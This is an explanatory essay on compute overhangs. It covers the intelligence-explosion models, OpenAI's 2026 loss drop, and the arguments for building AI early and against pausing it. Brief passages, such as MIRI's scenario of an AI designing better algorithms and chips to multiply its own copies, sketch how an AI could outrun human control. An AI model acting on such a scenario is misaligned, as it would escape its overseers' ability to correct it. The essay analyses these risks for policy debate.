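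The formula for research input also optimistically assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of compute, for example through smaller or better-designed experiments. If some experiments have to be large, the supply of chips will limit progress, however many AI researchers there are. Forethought mentions the economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as skeptics who doubted that such an explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. That is about one year's progress at the tenfold annual growth in effective compute that Forethought assumes.

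Training also takes time. A new method improves the AI systems doing the research only after someone trains a model with it, and training a leading model takes months. Forethought replied in its earlier paper that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A variant of the model in its later paper includes this trade-off and leads to broadly the same conclusion. Both papers also assume that nobody stops to inspect the results or restricts the use of AI in AI research.

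A newer objection rests on the finding that some methods work better at larger scale, as the Transformer did compared with the LSTM. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explained that if a method saves little compute on small training runs and a lot on large ones, part of its measured benefit comes from the extra chips that developers bought after discovering it. That part would disappear during an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

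Davidson thought the effect was small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. He illustrated the correction with an invented example in which a company finds that its 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient as those of 2025, but only 2.5 times as efficient if it holds compute at the 2025 level. On a logarithmic scale, that removes about a quarter of the progress. A correction of this size would lower *r* from 1.2 to 0.9, which turns an accelerating process into a slowing one. The real correction may be much smaller, but Forethought's median estimate of *r* is close enough to 1 that the correction would have to be smaller than in this example for progress to keep accelerating.

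Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public collections of text from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small training run, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. AI systems doing research could filter old text and write new text on existing chips, so a dependence on data does not rule out an intelligence explosion. But inventing better designs might not be enough to cause one.

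### The drop in OpenAI's loss

A sudden gain on existing chips should show up in the training records of a large AI company. OpenAI published such a record on November 22, 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026) described most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He therefore proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

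Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a language model's cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

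Most of the improvement came in a few months. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results for models since GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) reported that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of a shrinking amount of reducible loss. Effective compute in OpenAI's pretraining must therefore have grown much faster than before, unless the measurements are misleading.

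OpenAI's perplexity results may be artifacts of the test to some extent, because it used a small set of code from OpenAI's own systems and the company's newer models divide text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, mentions both problems and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve was an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubted. Mowshowitz also noticed that GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining.

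LessWrong user gw (2026) argued in a November comment in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw believed that OpenAI first applied this research, then used a "compute overhang" to do several larger runs in quick succession. gw was not certain of this, but considered it the leading explanation.

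If gw is right, the episode is a small real-world example of what the overhang argument predicts. Chips and methods built up behind a technical obstacle, and progress was unusually fast once it was gone. Meanwhile, OpenAI had been using the chips for serving customers, experiments and reinforcement learning, and could move some of them to pretraining.

The loss figures do not show how much of the drop came from software. If *b* is 0.05 in the scaling law loss = *E* + *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ, as in the earlier example, the effective compute needed to cut loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends heavily on *E*, the loss that no amount of compute can remove. It is about 37 times as much if *E* is 0, about 280 times if *E* is 0.3, and about 9,000 times if *E* is 0.5. Three and a half years of fivefold annual growth would multiply training compute by about 280. So the whole improvement since GPT-4 could have come from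 larger runs that OpenAI carried out late, or mostly from better methods. Raschka asked for a chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help to settle this.

Construction times give some indirect evidence. Large data centers take so long to build that companies had planned most of the machines used for pretraining in early 2026 well before the loss began to fall quickly. To that extent, the gain occurred on hardware that existed or was already on its way. But new chips kept arriving throughout the year, whereas the stock of chips in Forethought's model is fixed.

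Faster progress in loss has also not produced an equally clear jump in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR research note of December 5 about this mismatch. OpenAI's loss broke from its old trend, but two indexes of AI capability stayed on theirs. METR tentatively suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. A model with poorer pretraining might partly compensate by reasoning for longer, which would keep the capability trend smooth while loss was flat.

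In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and pointed out that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning at all. A company that improves only this second stage of training can release much better models without any change in loss, as OpenAI did until late 2025. An overhang in pretraining can therefore exist while users see steady progress, and using it up need not cause a takeoff.

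Pachocki also wrote in his post that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If AI systems produced them, those advances would test Forethought's model more directly than the 2026 figures can, especially if OpenAI also published each run's compute use.

### A method that works like the brain

These cases all involve improvements to the existing kind of AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a completely different kind could need far less compute. His evidence is that people learn language, mathematics and trades from the experience of a single lifetime. He thinks they do this with a fairly simple learning method, located mostly in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), and that researchers will eventually discover it.

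Byrnes had earlier estimated that about 10¹⁴ operations a second were probably enough to match a human brain. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so learning for that long would take about 10²³ operations, a third of the number used to train GPT-3 and a 5,000th of the number used to train Grok 4. Forethought assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research might take 10²⁸ FLOP to train and that human learning is about 10,000 times as efficient, which implies a similar figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for human learning.

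On Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, the overhang would be enormous. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At 30% of their top speed, they could run nearly 50 million copies of a program that needs that much computation. Companies bought these chips for language models, so the hardware would be there even if nobody had foreseen the new method. The classical argument assumed that the software would arrive late, when hardware was already abundant. Deep learning seemed to have disproved that premise, and this scenario restores it.

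The obvious objection, which Grace and Christiano made to Bostrom, is that a worse version should come first and developers would scale it up as soon as it showed promise. Byrnes answered that language models are useful early because they acquire skills that people have already worked out by imitating them, whereas a system that has to work things out for itself gets no such help. He expected such a system to look irrelevant until it was nearly as capable as a person, so investors would have no reason to give it a large cluster before then. He also expected that getting from that stage to superintelligence would take very little research.

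This explains why early versions might attract little money, but it does not show that the first successful version would be efficient. The human brain's efficiency, the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, indicates what a finished design can achieve. Korzekwa looked at earlier inventions and found that first versions usually perform far worse than finished designs. Researchers would also need many failed training runs to find the right design, and the compute for one lifetime of learning does not include those runs.

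Language models might also discover the brain-like method, or become about as capable without it. Byrnes expected them to fall short of superintelligence, but by late 2026 they were producing groundbreaking mathematics and doing part of the research at the companies that built them. In either case, the world would already have very powerful AI when the method arrived, so the jump in capability would be smaller.

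The size of the overhang when Byrnes's method arrives would depend mostly on how efficiently its first working version used compute. If that version needed 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support about 50,000 copies. They could support about 50 million only after somebody, or one of the copies, had made the program a thousand times as efficient.

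## The argument for building AI early, 2022 to 2025

If spare hardware can make a takeoff sudden, developers might prevent a sudden takeoff by using hardware as soon as it exists. In 2010 Sandberg had suggested developing some form of AI while computers were still scarce. By 2022 a few companies were deciding how fast to scale up their models, and people worried about AI risk were debating whether developing AI faster might make it safer. OpenAI adopted a version of the argument in February 2023.

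### Using hardware before it piles up

The argument has five premises:

1. The first powerful AI will use hardware inefficiently. If developers build it as soon as they can, it will need a large share of the world's suitable chips.
2. Such an AI cannot suddenly gain much more hardware, because little is left to take. Its growth depends on new chips and better methods, which arrive gradually.
3. Building AI early does not greatly speed up the production of chips or the discovery of better methods.
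4. People can adapt to gradual progress more safely than to a sudden jump.
5. This advantage is worth more than the years that people lose because powerful AI arrives sooner.

Suppose the first human-level AI needs a tenth of the world's suitable chips, and the number of chips doubles every two years. Ten copies can run at first and 640 after twelve years. If the same AI arrives twelve years later, all 640 copies can start at once. The world has 640 copies on the same date either way, but the early start gives people twelve years to get used to smaller numbers first.

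*Steelmanning OpenAI’s Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal*, a LessWrong post that tries to state the argument as strongly as possible, imagines language models being developed only once the hardware of 2030 exists. Researchers publish the Transformer in 2032, and by 2035 somebody has built GPT-8. In reality, OpenAI had only reached GPT-3 three years after the Transformer was published.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. In the example with 640 copies, the number of chips grows at the same rate whether or not anyone has built the AI. But useful AI attracts money for chips, as ChatGPT did in 2023.

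### OpenAI's safest quadrant

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought an early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four combinations. An early arrival seemed to make coordination easier, and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give researchers more time to learn from experiments how to make AI safe, and society more time to adapt.

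A late arrival with a slow takeoff sounds better still, since people would have extra time before the takeoff as well as during it. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2023 that he thought this combination was hard to get, according to the partial transcript in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?*. He also said that he was very afraid of fast takeoffs and that OpenAI had designed itself to have the most impact in a world with early AGI and a slow takeoff.

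OpenAI's policy of releasing each model as it improved came from the same reasoning. Altman told Fridman it would be scary to release nothing for a long time and then suddenly release a very powerful AGI. The forum user who transcribed the interview asked why OpenAI had not waited two or three years between ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart. A company can improve its models in steps small enough that no single release is a shock, but release them so quickly that people have very little time to adapt.

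OpenAI wrote in the essay that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute used for new models. Scott Alexander was wary of promises of future caution. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared OpenAI's essay to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

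Altman also expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition began slowly, because AI might speed up its own development. If he was right, using up hardware early would mostly lengthen the earlier stages. People could still learn from the weaker systems, but they might have little time to study the most dangerous ones.

The claim about coordination was also disputed. Supporters noted that only a few companies, all Western, were developing the most advanced AI in 2023, and that most of them acknowledged its risks. One reader of the essay replied that ChatGPT had massively accelerated the race between companies. On that view, OpenAI had both brought AGI closer and made coordination harder.

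### Trading time now for time later

Paul Christiano had used similar reasoning a month before OpenAI's essay. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they would rate highly. Critics said the work had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano answered that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer. He argued that progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realized their mistake.

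Christiano reasoned about money in the same way. He thought it would be significantly better if the training runs for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A developer that could raise at most $100 billion could then increase its spending only tenfold, instead of a hundredfold.

In a later online discussion, he guessed that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring powerful AI forward by only about half a year, because developers would still need time to train staff, build products, improve chips and raise money. The world would therefore lose a year now but regain half of it later, when AI was more advanced and safety research more useful. It would break even if time then was worth twice as much as time now.

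More generally, let *s* be the number of years by which powerful AI comes closer for each year of progress that developers bring forward. They get back 1 − *s* years, so the trade breaks even when:

value of a later year ÷ value of a year now = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

| *s* | Years regained later | How many times as valuable later time must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
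| 1 | 0 | No value is high enough |

By 2023, Christiano considered faster AI progress harmful on balance, though less harmful than people would guess if they ignored the overhang. He thought that speeding up AI had probably changed from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, the world would probably be better off, with more time to respond and more good safety research. As powerful AI gets closer, present time becomes more valuable, so there is less to gain by giving it up for more time later.

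A researcher at AI Impacts answered with some evidence that *s* might be close to 1. In preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, progress did not seem to slow after a large advance. The dataset was small and the researcher had not analyzed it rigorously, so this is weak evidence against Christiano's guess of one half.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, objected that nobody can clearly separate using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. ChatGPT illustrates the difficulty. A reader of Christiano's post thought ChatGPT's release had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably from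 GPT-4. Both could be right. Even if ChatGPT mainly revealed existing abilities, and so removed an overhang in public understanding, it also drew in money that paid for new abilities and more chips.

Katja Grace had already considered several arguments for speed in *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022 (Grace, 2022). She wrote that steady progress might stop any one group from suddenly getting far ahead and help people judge correctly what AI could do. If developers could delay AI by only a limited amount, it might be better to save the delay until safety researchers had more advanced systems to study. She also wrote that if funding for hardware grew at its own pace, rapid progress now might force slower progress later.

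Grace found these arguments plausible "but also plausibly wrong", and she knew of no decisive analysis. She therefore favored actions that are good under many assumptions, such as slowing a dangerous technology, over following a specific theory that would be terrible to follow if it was wrong. She also noted that public opinion can change quickly, so one year of delay might win several more. The exchange rate in the table leaves out this possibility, because it treats the lost year as time that people could only have used once.

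### Seven trillion dollars for chips

In February 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion from investors to make more AI chips. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s wish on a $7 trillion star* said $7 trillion was larger than the whole semiconductor industry. It was also about 180 times the $39 billion the US government was investing in chip manufacturing.

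The day after the report, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused Altman of contradicting his own essay. Lovely's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that a larger supply of chips would increase the compute overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise the full sum, but even 1% of it would nearly double what the world had spent on chipmaking equipment the year before. He wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be good to hear that from him. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Altman responded to critics of the plan by saying people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks predicting failure.

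Whether the plan contradicts the essay depends on what makes AGI arrive early. If researchers find better methods while chips are scarce, the first AGI has little hardware to expand into. If manufacturers produce far more chips, AGI may also come sooner, but the new factories will keep supplying it with hardware afterwards. In the earlier example, the number of copies grows from 10 to 640 in twelve years if chips double every two years, but in six years if new factories make chips double every year.

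The best defense of Altman came from someone who worked on AI chips and commented on Lovely's essay at LessWrong. The commenter imagined that investors ignored AI for 20 years while the price of computing halved every two and a half years. Hardware that cost $7 trillion at the start would then cost about $27 billion, and one developer could buy it all and suddenly train a far larger model. If AI companies put every new chip to work as soon as it was made, they would see how each slightly larger model behaved and might discover its dangers before anyone had enough hardware for superintelligence. Chips designed for today's models might also run a very different kind of AI poorly.

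Altman's account of demand supports part of this defense. In September 2025 he visited Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were building an 800-acre data center complex for Stargate, their infrastructure project. According to Fortune (2025), he said that the site was a small fraction of what they were building and that even all of it would not meet demand for ChatGPT. If he was right about demand, few of the new chips would sit idle.

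Steven Byrnes objected in the LessWrong discussion that Altman could run OpenAI the same way with or without a huge chip project, so the project should not be compared with a world in which investors ignore AI. He argued that the project would leave the world with more chips and that, even if most were specialized, some could probably run a new kind of AI. He compared this to someone who wants fewer red cars on the road and builds 100 car factories because the market for blue cars is growing. He also noted that extra chips could make a takeoff faster by bringing its end forward more than its start.

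The defense shows that a growing supply of chips need not leave any of them idle. But a much more efficient program could take over the chips that run today's AI. Using every chip as soon as it arrives therefore prevents a sudden jump in AI capabilities only if programs also improve in small steps.

OpenAI kept expanding its supply of computing power. In August 2025 Altman predicted that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centers, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). Lovely commented in the LessWrong discussion that his essay had aged well, since OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion that year.

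In February 2026 Altman said that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that he based this expectation of AGI on how much OpenAI's AI was speeding up the company's research. The 2023 essay had treated this kind of acceleration as possible, and more data centers would increase it.

### Gradual change may not be enough

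Lovely criticized Altman for inconsistency but took the danger of a compute overhang seriously. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejected the argument for speed in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares had reviewed a draft of Altman's 2023 essay.

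MIRI's first objection was that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence took many generations, so nobody living through it would have noticed a jump. But it was quick by the standards of evolution, and the move from pre-industrial to industrial civilization was quicker still. Other animals could not adapt to either. A takeoff could likewise pass through every intermediate level of ability and still be too fast for human institutions to adapt to.

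A large AI could also create its own overhang. MIRI imagined an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power but is clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. These might soon let a thousand smarter-than-human AIs think thousands of times faster than people. As evidence that AI could become far more efficient, MIRI noted that a data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much energy as a large light bulb. At 100 watts per person, a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as ten million people. The comparison suggests a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI could achieve it.

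Premise 2 of the argument for speed also doesn't account for the difference between the hardware needed to train an AI and the hardware needed to run it. As MIRI noted, even if training an AI took most of the world's hardware, that hardware could run many copies of the AI once training ended.

The last objection would apply even if intelligence had no thresholds. Developers grow an AI through training instead of designing its goals, and MIRI thought nobody was close to knowing how to make one reliably care about what its developers wanted. Building more AIs as early as possible would not solve this problem. MIRI called the idea "practically a non sequitur" and cited earlier writing by Soares on why safety research needs serial effort, meaning steps researchers must complete one after another.

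Christiano and MIRI therefore disagreed about what safety research needs most. Christiano expected most of the effective work to happen once researchers could study systems close to the dangerous ones, so he valued extra time at that stage. But if the work requires a sequence of discoveries that takes twelve years, speeding up AI to arrive in ten years instead of fifteen leaves too little time, however smoothly it arrives. Studying early models could still help, but in this example it would have to shorten the sequence by at least two years.

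## The argument against pausing AI training

OpenAI's essay had suggested that leading developers might someday have to limit the growth of compute. A month later, in March 2023, thousands of AI scientists, business people and others signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which said that the time had come. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably.

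The signatories did not ask anyone to stop other work on AI. Chip companies could keep improving their chips, developers could train smaller models, and researchers could improve their methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once in their next large training runs.

### Six months of backlog

A six-month pause would leave a fairly small backlog. Epoch AI has measured 49% annual growth in computing per dollar since 2023, which amounts to 22% in six months. If methods also improved twofold to tenfold a year, a fixed budget would buy 1.7 to 3.9 times as much effective compute after the pause as before it. Without a pause, effective compute would grow by more than this in six months, because developers' budgets rise as well.

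Scott Alexander summarized a September 2023 debate about pausing AI between people who considered it dangerous. He reported that nobody would argue for the plain six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large models, so the pause might not delay anything. A jump in progress after the pause could also make things worse.

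An overhang can support two conclusions about a longer pause. Suppose developers would normally need four years to get from today's models to dangerous ones, but would need only three after a two-year pause, because chips and methods would accumulate in the meantime. Dangerous AI would then arrive after five years instead of four, so the pause would gain one year. The weaker conclusion is that pausing delays dangerous AI by less than the length of the pause. The stronger conclusion is that pausing does harm, because safety researchers would have only three years, instead of four, to study models better than today's. In this example, the stronger conclusion holds only if that lost year is worth more than two extra years with today's models.

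### A jump when the pause ends

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, defended the stronger conclusion in *AI pause will likely backfire*, her contribution to the 2023 debate. She argued that safety researchers learn by trying a method on a real model, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She wrote that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to test, and their theoretical work achieved very little and spread misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions. Research would stall, and plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could disprove them.

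Belrose also argued that a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause would leave researchers little time to correct mistakes, and could produce an AI much smarter than they are, even with the help of every AI they already trust. She pointed out that people on the other side of the debate shared this fear. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get things right on the first critical try, and Soares compared safe AGI to a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Belrose considered fast takeoff the main reason to think there would be only one try, so in her view a pause that made it more likely would increase the danger its supporters wanted to reduce.

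This requires the pause to end abruptly. Belrose doubted that every country would join the agreement. Countries outside it would continue to develop AI, and as they caught up, politicians elsewhere would feel pressure to lift the restrictions quickly instead of in stages. Meanwhile, some developers would exploit loopholes, for example by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. David Manheim, another participant, objected that nobody was proposing a temporary halt followed by the removal of all limits.

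Belrose's main objection to a worldwide pause was that it could lead to tyranny. She ranked the added risk of a fast takeoff from the overhang second. In the discussion under her essay, she estimated a 30% to 40% chance that a global pause would lead to tyranny if governments managed to enforce it, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1% to 2%. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is much more dangerous would worry more about a fast takeoff, but would also place more value on extra time for research.

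The first step of Belrose's argument also depends on how much researchers can learn from the models they already have. The pause proposed in the open letter would have left them free to study GPT-4. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, thought in 2023 that researchers could learn a huge amount from existing models.

### A ban on large runs alone

Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His ideal pause would cover general improvements in AI, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and new algorithms that could contribute significantly to more capable AI, so neither chips nor methods could accumulate. He thought it might have to last for decades, possibly as a series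 of pauses with small steps forward between them.

He worried that campaigning for this would produce a weaker, temporary ban on large training runs alone. Chip production would expand and algorithms would improve. Developers could also make existing models more capable without another expensive training run, for example by giving them new tools.

Karnofsky described several ways such a ban could end. Developers might find a way to scale up that the law did not cover, or governments might accept safety measures that looked attractive but were inadequate. People might also decide that supporters of the pause had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be "extraordinarily fast", and the international race could be more intense than if nobody had paused.

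Karnofsky thought a partial pause would probably be good if the US Congress banned training runs larger than those of 2023, with broad public support and no planned end until the risks were well understood. He thought so even if the law did not restrict hardware or algorithms, because it would show other countries how serious the problem was and might lead to stronger controls. But he opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. Both bans would build up the same backlog, but they differ in how likely they are to collapse before anyone strengthens them. He had little confidence in either judgment.

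Controlling hardware as well would be expensive. One reader replied to Karnofsky that a pause on hardware lasting more than ten years would probably put companies like Nvidia out of business and seriously damage TSMC, and doubted that the public would support it. A ban on large training runs is easier to pass partly because it leaves the chip industry alone, but that also means chips would accumulate.

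### A pause that nobody dares to lift

Matthew Barnett also argued in the 2023 debate that a pause may never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions. Scientists soon ended their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But Germany declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country.

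Barnett thought the overhang could make a pause endless. The longer a pause lasts, the bigger the jump people expect when it ends, and the more reason they have to extend it. If the pause never ended, developers would never get to use the overhang.

He also doubted that governments could sustain a pause for more than a few decades without something like a global police state. The price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made hardware ten times as expensive, the price would return to its old level within seven to ten years. Better methods would shorten this time. In computer vision, the compute needed for a given result was halving about every nine months, a rate that would offset a tenfold price increase in two and a half years.

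Barnett thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Governments would then have to watch everyone who could spend that much on computing. He concluded that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, but was uncertain about a brief one. If enforcement fails after many years, the backlog will be very large, and the first people to use it may be those willing to break the law.

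### Bostrom on when to pause

Twelve years after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) listed an overhang among 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, he wrote, its end could bring explosive advances that are riskier than steady ones, and people would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it.

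Most of the paper is about how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average. Safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Let *p* be the chance that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. In the simplest version of the model, the best delay in years is:

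delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If *p* is 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it quickly.

The formula leaves out overhangs, but the model can still show how much an overhang would have to raise the risk to make a pause harmful. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year, a five-year pause brings it down to about 30%. Even counting the people who die during the pause, average life expectancy rises unless the overhang pushes the risk back above 44%. If research reduces the risk by only 3% a year, the pause brings it down to 43%, and an overhang that added one percentage point would make the pause harmful.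 The case against pausing therefore depends as much on how productive safety research would be as on the size of the overhang.

Bostrom thought the best time to pause was after somebody had built an AGI but before its full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years, and it is often worth reaching that stage sooner. He summed this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected safety research to advance very quickly in the first weeks or months after an AGI was built, when researchers could test the actual system and get help from it.

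Such a pause would itself create a small overhang, because factories would keep making chips while the finished AGI was held back. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, a six-month pause would increase the number of copies that could run by a factor of about 1.8.

The length of a pause also depends on who imposes it. A leading developer can pause until a competitor catches up, which in early 2026 meant a few months at most. Governments could maintain a longer pause, and Bostrom thought an international ban was the kind of pause most likely to become permanent. He did not think his models alone justified any particular policy, but he found many of the ways a pause could backfire quite plausible.

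### Progress that society has not absorbed

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, took a more favorable view of pausing in March 2026. He too counted overhangs among the possible drawbacks. He worried that built-up AI progress could harm a civilization that had not adapted to it, even if developers kept full control of their AI. If five years of progress reached the public in one year, employers, schools and courts would have a fifth of the usual time to adjust.

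Carlsmith nevertheless thought at least a few years of delay would probably be worthwhile if countries could coordinate well. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and he put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. By this reasoning, a delay is worth continuing as long as each year lowers the risk from AI by at least some amount between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Bostrom's model uses a yearly death risk of 2.5%, more than three times Carlsmith's figure, and leaves out future generations, to whom Carlsmith gives a lot of weight. Both differences make Carlsmith more willing to wait.

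He expected that better methods would limit how long a pause could last. According to an estimate he cited, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer pauses, a rival that continues with a tenth as much compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth as much catches up in about four and a half. If the compute needed instead falls tenfold each year, the rate Ho considered most likely in 2026, the first rival would need only one year and the second two.

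These times could be longer, because a pause would probably leave researchers with less compute for experiments. They could also be shorter if AI took over more of the research. Carlsmith suggested that governments could lower the legal limit on compute as methods improved. He thought controls on computing power could work for at least a few years, but he was much less sure about decades. In his account, a backlog of methods mainly shortens the time a pause can gain.

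### Restarting from a worse position

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht argued that a pause would be a mistake even for someone who cared only about catastrophic risks. He wrote it in 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction in the United States.

Leicht saw little or no compute overhang at the time. Researchers had found the necessary ideas about as early as possible, and each advance was only just feasible on the available chips. Progress therefore had to wait for hardware, which gave people time to deal with risks as they appeared. Only companies with enormous data centers could build the most advanced AI, so governments knew whom to regulate. This situation was close to what OpenAI had hoped to achieve by building AI early.

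Leicht feared that a pause would end these favorable conditions. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to his essay, he wrote that AI companies would probably suffer badly and that some of their chips would go to other uses. But everyone would still know that advanced AI was feasible, and companies and governments would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that needed less hardware and were easier to hide. Many of the old chips might no longer be available for AI, but developers would restart with the knowledge they had before and would be harder to control.

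Leicht also expected any pause to be limited to the United States, at least at first. Politicians could pass a national ban before the next election, whereas a treaty would take much longer. Computing power, money and researchers would then move abroad. The bill included export controls on chips to prevent this, but Leicht thought the supply chain would eventually move too. A ban on data centers would let fewer chips pile up in the United States than the 2023 letter would have, but it would not stop other countries from adding their own.

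These writers reach different conclusions partly because they imagine different pauses:

| Writer | What builds up | How long the pause lasts | Effect of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose | Chips and methods | Until countries outside it start to catch up | Harmful |
| Karnofsky | Chips, methods and ways to improve existing models | Until the ban fails or loses support | Harmful if the ban is fragile, probably good if it has broad support |
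| Barnett | Chips and methods | More than ten years | Probably harmful, but uncertain for a brief pause |
| Bostrom | Chips, methods and a lack of adaptation | Ideally months to a few years, after AGI exists | Often good if short and late, harmful if done badly |
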